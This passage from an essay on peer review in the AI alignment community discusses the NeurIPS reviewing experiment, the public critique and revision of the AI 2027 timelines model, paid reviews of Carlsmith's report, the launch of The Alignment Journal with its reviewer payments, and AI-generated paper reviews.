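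If each committee had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 38%. Acceptance therefore carries some information, but not much about papers near the borderline. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later compared the reviewers' scores with citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to be cited more, but among accepted papers there was no correlation between scores and citations. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

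A forum's votes can also favour authors who are already popular. Simply Statistics argued that if journals stopped selecting papers, readers would choose them by popularity and by how many Twitter followers the author had. Journals are also biased towards famous names, but unknown authors can get in. In *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), Andrew Gelman thought people liked peer review because it seemed better than "political review" and "pal review", in which reviewers trade favours or help their friends. He considered this the wrong comparison because the actual alternative was reviewing papers after publication.

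### The AI 2027 timelines model

A dispute in 2025 shows how public correction works when the subject is famous. In April of that year the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published AI 2027, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI. Almost a million people visited the story's website in the first few weeks. A technical supplement estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply.

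The simpler of the supplement's two models used *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a person. In the model, the time horizon started at 15 minutes and took about 4.5 months to double for the first time. In one version, given a probability of about 40%, each doubling also took 10% less time than the one before.

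That June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. He pointed out that the doubling times in this version form a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

Because each doubling takes less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes requires about 36 more doublings. These would add more than 13 years at a steady 4.5 months each, but with shrinking doubling times they don't delay the date at which the curve reaches infinity. When a Reddit user tried this starting value in the group's own simulation, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

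Titotal found little evidence for this equation, though he acknowledged that an equation can be useful over a short period even if it eventually breaks down. He fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 available data points, and they matched the data almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months.

Titotal also ran the model backwards. The model assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and it implied that progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters had estimated a speed-up of only 3% to 30%. Titotal complained that members of the group had shared a graph as their prediction, though neither model had produced it. He also objected that the second model's code used the forecasters' own guesses when it was supposed to use a curve fitted to benchmark scores. He first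 called the omission of these guesses from the write-up a falsehood, then found them in one of its tables and apologised.

AI Futures Project answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It blamed the problem with past speeds on a bug, and fixing that bug moved the median arrival date by about nine months. It paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The group then fixed everything the two had raised and made some smaller changes of its own. With parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, these revisions moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

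The AI Futures Project kept its position on the main disagreement. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. It now thought it should have given such growth more weight. The argument supports some acceleration eventually, but not the specific assumption that, starting in 2025, each doubling takes exactly 10% less time than the last. The group replaced the whole model that December.

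### Whether a journal would have caught it sooner

The economist Tyler Cowen had long argued that writing about AI doom needed traditional peer review and formal modelling. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he called a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts a vindication of that view. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, answered in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*: "This is the peer! This is the review!" In his view, the system had worked as it should, because somebody had posted a partly wrong answer, a critic had examined it in detail, and the authors had improved it.

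The correction came quickly, about two months after publication, when a conference might not yet have returned its first reviews. Forum readers also welcomed it, which is evidence against the charge that the readership is sympathetic. Titotal's critique had 273 karma on LessWrong when Mowshowitz wrote, more than any of Mowshowitz's own posts had received, although it attacked work by well-known members of the community.

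titotal at first meant to ignore AI 2027, and examined its model only because the story kept spreading and a video about it got millions of views. Mowshowitz concluded that authors who want peer review should earn it by getting views. If review depends on views, obscure work will go unchecked, and popular work will be checked only after most of its readers have seen it. A reader who defended journals against Mowshowitz also raised the problem of late review, arguing that most people who saw the original would never see the critique, but would notice pages of supplementary analysis and assume that the authors knew what they were doing.

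AI 2027 had also been reviewed privately. People involved in it said in the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* that dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, had given feedback on drafts of the story. The group sent the timelines write-up to everyone who saw the later drafts, but one of its authors believed that almost none of them had looked at it. The authors also asked a few forecasters to review the write-up, mainly to estimate the model's parameters, but nobody raised titotal's criticisms.

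Even running the code did not reveal all of the simulation's problems. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that its author had experimented with the simulation before titotal's critique appeared. The author found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, but did not realise how strange it was and missed several other problems.

A journal reviewer would at least have been assigned to read the model. Finding the infinite curve problem takes only school algebra, so a competent modeller who wrote out the equation would probably have noticed it. The bug was harder to find, and the trials with planted errors give little reason to expect two reviewers to have found everything titotal did. Cowen is probably right that review before publication would have removed the most obvious fault. It is less clear that this would have justified delaying a forecast about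 the next two years by months.

A reviewer might also have asked what the model was for. One commenter said that most people they had told outside AI research were extremely surprised that the story did not come from the model. Oliver Habryka, who had helped with AI 2027, described the model as a rough check on existing beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, thought this understated its role, because the group had developed the model and the story together and would have rewritten the story if the model had made 2027 look implausible. Neither description was prominent in what the public read.

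### Paid reviews and bounties

Some funders and authors have tried to get the benefits of assigned reviewers without a journal. In 2021 Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of a long report by its employee Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause a catastrophe by 2070. It published many of the reviews with Carlsmith's replies. The reviewers included Nate Soares of MIRI and several academic philosophers, and their estimates of the risk ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. Readers could see how much the reviewers disagreed, which a journal's decision to accept or reject a paper would not have shown.

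Thorstad was one of those philosophers, and he later criticised this kind of review. He thought that named reviewers have a reason to be gentle with an author and with a foundation that has paid them well, and that the foundation was almost certain to publish its reports whatever the reviewers wrote. The second complaint is more serious. Being named evidently didn't stop Thorstad from disagreeing, since his own estimate was among the lowest.

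A bounty rewards anyone who finds an error, so the author doesn't need to know whom to ask. But a critic who spends a week confirming that a model is sound gets nothing. Bounties also pay little. Titotal received $500 for a critique almost as long as the write-up it examined, which he worked on in his spare time.

### A journal for alignment

Shimi had proposed a dedicated journal in January 2021, in *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. It would have published its reviews under the reviewers' names, since he thought anonymity was impossible in such a small field. Several commenters thought it was too early for a journal. One recalled that safety researchers dismissed papers in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence as probably not worth reading, and thought a new journal might have no more prestige. Another warned that it could isolate alignment researchers further from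 mainstream AI. A third preferred to wait until more than 20 great papers a year were failing to get into leading venues, and guessed the number was then about two.

The field now has a peer-reviewed journal, *The Alignment Journal*, which opened to all authors on October 22, 2026, after a period of invitation-only submissions. Its senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had stayed away from LessWrong, and Jan Kulveit, who posts there. The journal lists papers under review on its website, pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each accepted paper.

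*An Alignment Journal*, the organisers' plan from April, describes how the payments might work. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 a page, and double that for an excellent report. Each week before a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing the public summary would add $300. A satisfactory review of a 20-page paper would earn $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent one that arrived two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers called this an experiment in incentives and said they would change or abandon it if it had bad effects.

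The organisers had already tried smaller payments at a 2025 conference, which cost about $850 a paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to continue the discussion, perhaps because their payment did not depend on it. The organisers had also expected authors to dispute the public summaries, but they seldom did.

The summaries address a weakness of journals, which usually hide reviewers' reservations from readers. However, only accepted papers will have a summary, and authors who can't agree to the wording may withdraw their paper. So readers will not see the most damaging reviews, whereas anyone can read a hostile comment on a forum.

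The journal also provides outside review only if it recruits reviewers from outside the alignment field. Its planners say they want to draw heavily on neighbouring disciplines. If they rely mainly on established alignment researchers, each paper will still have assigned reviewers whom the author must answer, but those reviewers may share the author's assumptions and know the same literature.

### AI reviewers

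Authors can now get feedback without waiting for a human reader. The Alignment Journal's planners singled out Refine, a commercial service that produces an AI-written report on a paper in about half an hour for $30 to $50. They said people generally considered its reports much better than those from ordinary chatbots, though that doesn't measure how many errors it finds. A proposal on the journal's development blog would show reviewers such reports only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI doesn't influence their first judgement.

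An AI reviewer will read an appendix that busy colleagues skip, and it is well suited to checking algebra like that in the AI 2027 model. When authors can write their proofs in a formal language, a proof checker can confirm every step, as Lean did for the conjecture about natural latents. Someone still has to decide whether the theorem supports the conclusion in the title. Forum authors can easily use these tools before they post, without anyone's permission. But they can also ignore the results, and readers will not know unless the authors publish the report.
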